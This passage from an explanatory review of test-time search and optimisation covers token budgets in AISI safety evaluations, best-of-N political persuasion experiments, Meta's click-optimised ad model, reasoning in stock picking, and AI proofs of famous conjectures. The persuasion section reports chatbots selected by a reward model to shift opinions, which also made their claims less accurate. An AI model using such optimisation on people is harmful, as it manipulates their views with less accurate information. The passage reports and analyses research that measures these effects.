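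A fixed token budget mostly cuts off the longest tasks. Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly as human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If the test stops before the agent has used that many, its failure is only weak evidence that the model could not have done the task.

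Tillman argues that compute extrapolation makes this harder, because a model might become dangerous at a budget far above any that evaluators tried. Testing at every possible budget would cost too much. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget beyond which more compute doesn't help a model solve harder tasks, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until such forecasts are reliable, a safety test that finds no dangerous ability is evidence that the model lacks it only at budgets up to the one tested.

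## Effects measured on people, markets and open problems

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks or simulated users. Researchers have also measured how optimised systems affect people's opinions, ad clicks and investment returns. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. What we can learn about planning from each case depends on whether the measured outcome was the one someone wanted, how reliable the feedback was, and what the researchers compared the result with.

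### Choosing persuasive replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested best-of-N on people. In three experiments, adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The experiments included 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The researchers assigned conditions at random, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

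The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict how persuasive an unfinished conversation would turn out to be. This reward model is a value function of the kind Levine proposed, and it learned from conversations with real people, unlike the systems that planned with simulated donors. In the later experiments, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one that the reward model rated most persuasive.

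The researchers also trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. The table gives the opinion change that each method added, in points on the 0–100 scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect.

| Models | Method | Added opinion change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 405 billion weights) | Choosing among 12 replies | +2.32 | below 0.001 |
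| Llama 3.1 (8 and 405 billion weights) | Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 | 0.230 |
| Frontier models, second experiment | Choosing among 12 replies | −0.08 | 0.864 |
| Frontier models, third experiment | Choosing among 20 replies | +0.80 | below 0.001 |
| Frontier models, both experiments | Choosing among 12 or 20 replies | +0.63 | 0.003 |

Without the reward model, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so using it to choose replies made them about a third more persuasive. The comparison isolates the effect of selection because nothing else differed.

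Luck may explain why imitation did so little. As with the large donations discussed earlier, some conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. The reward model compares replies to the same participant, so that person's openness to persuasion affects all the candidate replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped frontier models less because their replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. By a rough calculation, the frontier models' replies in the third experiment varied in persuasiveness only about 30% as much as the Llama models' replies, if the reward model judged all replies equally well. The calculation assumes persuasiveness follows a bell curve, where the best of 12 draws averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Unfamiliar writing is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o,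 since the reward model had learned from GPT-4o's conversations. The system chose only among replies to the same prompt, and the researchers expect choosing among different persuasion strategies to work better.

An instruction could increase persuasion about as much as selection. Across the experiments, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the participant, such as age and political views, added only 0.43 points on average.

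### What selection did to accuracy

Selection added 1.15 checkable claims to the Llama models' average conversation and lowered the share of claims rated accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims, and on a sample its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The number of claims, true or false, predicted persuasion, and the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce more errors. But the false claims don't seem to have persuaded people because they were false. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

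The 2.22-point fall came from fairly mild selection, since choosing among 12 candidates shifts the distribution of each reply by a KL divergence of at most 1.57 from the original model. Changing the model version had a much larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

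The experiments measured opinions right after a conversation, whereas a political campaign wants votes. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, but that experiment predated the reward model. If the extra 2.32 points faded at the same rate, slightly less than one point would remain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people outside a paid survey may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long.

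### Training on clicks

Meta tested training-time optimisation on Facebook with AdLlama, a model that rewrites an advertiser's text in several ways (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The advertiser then chooses which versions to use.

Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same image and audience. Meta could therefore compare the texts' click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click, with the rest of the ad unchanged. From these pairs, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two texts would do better. They had also tried predicting each text's click-through rate directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. Reinforcement learning then maximised

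reward − β × KL divergence − α × length

This is the usual objective with a penalty of α per token, added because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate rewritten ads. Both came from the same seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, so an ad that would have drawn 300 clicks from 10,000 views would draw about 320. The p-value was 0.0296, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 13%. The trial is good evidence of some improvement but only loosely estimates its size.

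Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from. Advertisers in both groups could edit or ignore the suggestions. The 6.7% gain is therefore the effect of offering a better writing tool, and the effect of AdLlama's wording alone could be larger or smaller.

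The trial tested training towards an outcome but did not test search. To compare the two, Meta would have needed a third group, in which the imitation model wrote many texts and the click reward model picked the best ones. The trial also doesn't isolate the benefit of reinforcement learning itself, because the imitation model hadn't learned from click data. A model that imitated only the most-clicked ads would have been a closer comparison.

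Clicks were plentiful and came from real users, so the feedback was reliable for the outcome Meta measured. But advertisers mostly want sales. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that attracts people who never buy anything would still receive a high reward. The researchers describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but a rise in clicks doesn't establish that.

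### Longer reasoning about stocks

In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more reasoning at test time leads to better investments. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, a model scored 100 American stocks by their expected return over the next five days. The trades followed a fixed rule of buying the ten highest-scoring stocks, betting against the ten lowest-scoring ones, and holding these positions for five days. Chen and Wang simulated the returns from historical prices, with a trading cost of 0.1% of the amount bought or sold.

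The control used the same model, prompt, data and trading rule, but with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The researchers repeated the comparison with three models and three kinds of information: price and volume statistics, news, and news with company names and dates removed. The table shows how much low reasoning effort changed the daily return, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), with 95% confidence intervals.

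| Model | Statistics | News | News without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | +6.2 (−7.2 to 19.6) | +0.4 (−9.0 to 9.8) | +1.4 (−6.8 to 9.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +3.5 (−2.5 to 9.6) | −0.6 (−5.9 to 4.7) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.8 (−6.2 to 7.7) | −0.1 (−8.1 to 7.8) | −1.1 (−8.4 to 6.2) |

None of the nine comparisons shows a reliable benefit, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.25 basis points a day worthwhile, or about 0.6 percentage points over the 241 days. The true effect would have had to be 6.2 to 19.2 basis points a day, or 15 to 46 percentage points over the same period, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the effect is zero.

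Chen and Wang also repeated the test on 48 of the dates to measure variation between runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning effort changed the return on news without names by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points in three runs. With DeepSeek-Flash, low effort lowered the return in all three runs, by 9.0 basis points on average (interval −16.2 to −1.8). They classify this as harm, but the same comparison over the full year gave a small, inconclusive gain, so the harm may be specific to those dates. Repeated runs average out randomness in the model's answers but add no new days of market data.

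Based on the paper's totals, GPT-5.6 Luna used only about 90 reasoning tokens per batch of 25 stocks at low effort, while DeepSeek-Flash averaged about 22,000 across its low, high and maximum settings. The GPT result therefore tests very little extra reasoning, and DeepSeek-Flash gives a stronger test. On the repeated dates, DeepSeek-Flash's average return was lower at maximum effort than with no reasoning for all three kinds of information, though these differences could be due to chance.

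The study measured profit after costs, which is close to what an investor wants, but the models had little feedback to reason with. A model can often check its steps in a mathematics problem, but it can't check on the day whether a stock will rise that week. The models also showed little trading skill for extra reasoning to improve, since 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparisons lost money on average. The study didn't use an evaluator to choose among several answers, so it is evidence about longer reasoning and not about best-of-N.

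### The proofs of autumn 2026

Proofs are much easier to check than investments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of results from an unreleased model, and it describes them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) counts 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

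The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was also proved in November, and its proof has one of the more specific accounts of a search. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and give a value between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much flipping it changes the value on average. The conjecture says that if a polynomial has degree d and its values vary by a fixed amount across strings, some bit must have an influence of at least a fixed power of 1/d, however long the string is.

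This matters for quantum computing because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum computer answers "yes". An ordinary computer can predict that answer for most strings by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining one, until the rest hardly matter. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

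PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the startup, Physical Superintelligence, found the proof. Its research system ran instances of an unreleased Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

The amount of search in a three-day run depends on how many instances were running, which PSI's description of the run doesn't include. One instance writing 100 tokens a second would produce about 26 million tokens in three days, and a thousand instances would produce 26 billion. Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, also reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he doesn't know what PSI's system contributed beyond the model itself.

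OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). This suggests that the model could often find a proof without a separate program managing a tree of attempts. The agent may still have searched a lot, because it can try and abandon many approaches within a long run. The statement is not enough to tell how many prompts failed.

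### Successes without a comparison group

Readers who see only a company's announced successes may think its system is far more reliable than it is. If a system has a 5% chance of proving a hard conjecture in one run, a company that tries 20 such conjectures once each will have one proof to announce on average. In September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get ten earlier solutions. If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%.

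Leaving out the failures hides how often the system succeeds and how much compute each success takes, though it doesn't make a proof that Lean has accepted any less correct.

A few failures are public. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't succeed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of Riemann's zeta function satisfy the hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture wasn't among OpenAI's October results and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. If so, PSI succeeded where OpenAI had failed, but the difference could have come from the model, the research system, the amount of compute or luck.

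The Riemann hypothesis allows a rough before-and-after comparison between a failure in August and a proof in November. The comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because the model may also have changed and Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that Alpöge first released a short statement and millions of lines of Lean code. The full proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

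This success is less open to the suspicion that AI companies announce whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He also expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". The stock-trading study is consistent with this emphasis on testing, since longer reasoning brought no clear gain where the model couldn't test its answers.

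The nearest thing to a replication came on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Under the conjecture, computing the permanent of a matrix takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations, with Anthropic's the stronger. Because two companies proved the same theorem, a lucky run by one unusual system is a less likely explanation. The proofs don't show how much the models relied on what they learned in training and how much on search.

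The checker's feedback is reliable, but mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and that only some had Lean certificates. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found the paper on it nearly impossible to read without AI help. However, four researchers at MIT and Stanford studied the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and wrote a clearer exposition.

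Companies could measure how much search contributes by choosing a list of open problems in advance and running the same model on each one as a single agent, as many independent agents, and as the full research system. They would need to give each method the same compute, publish every failure, and compare the number of proofs each method produced.
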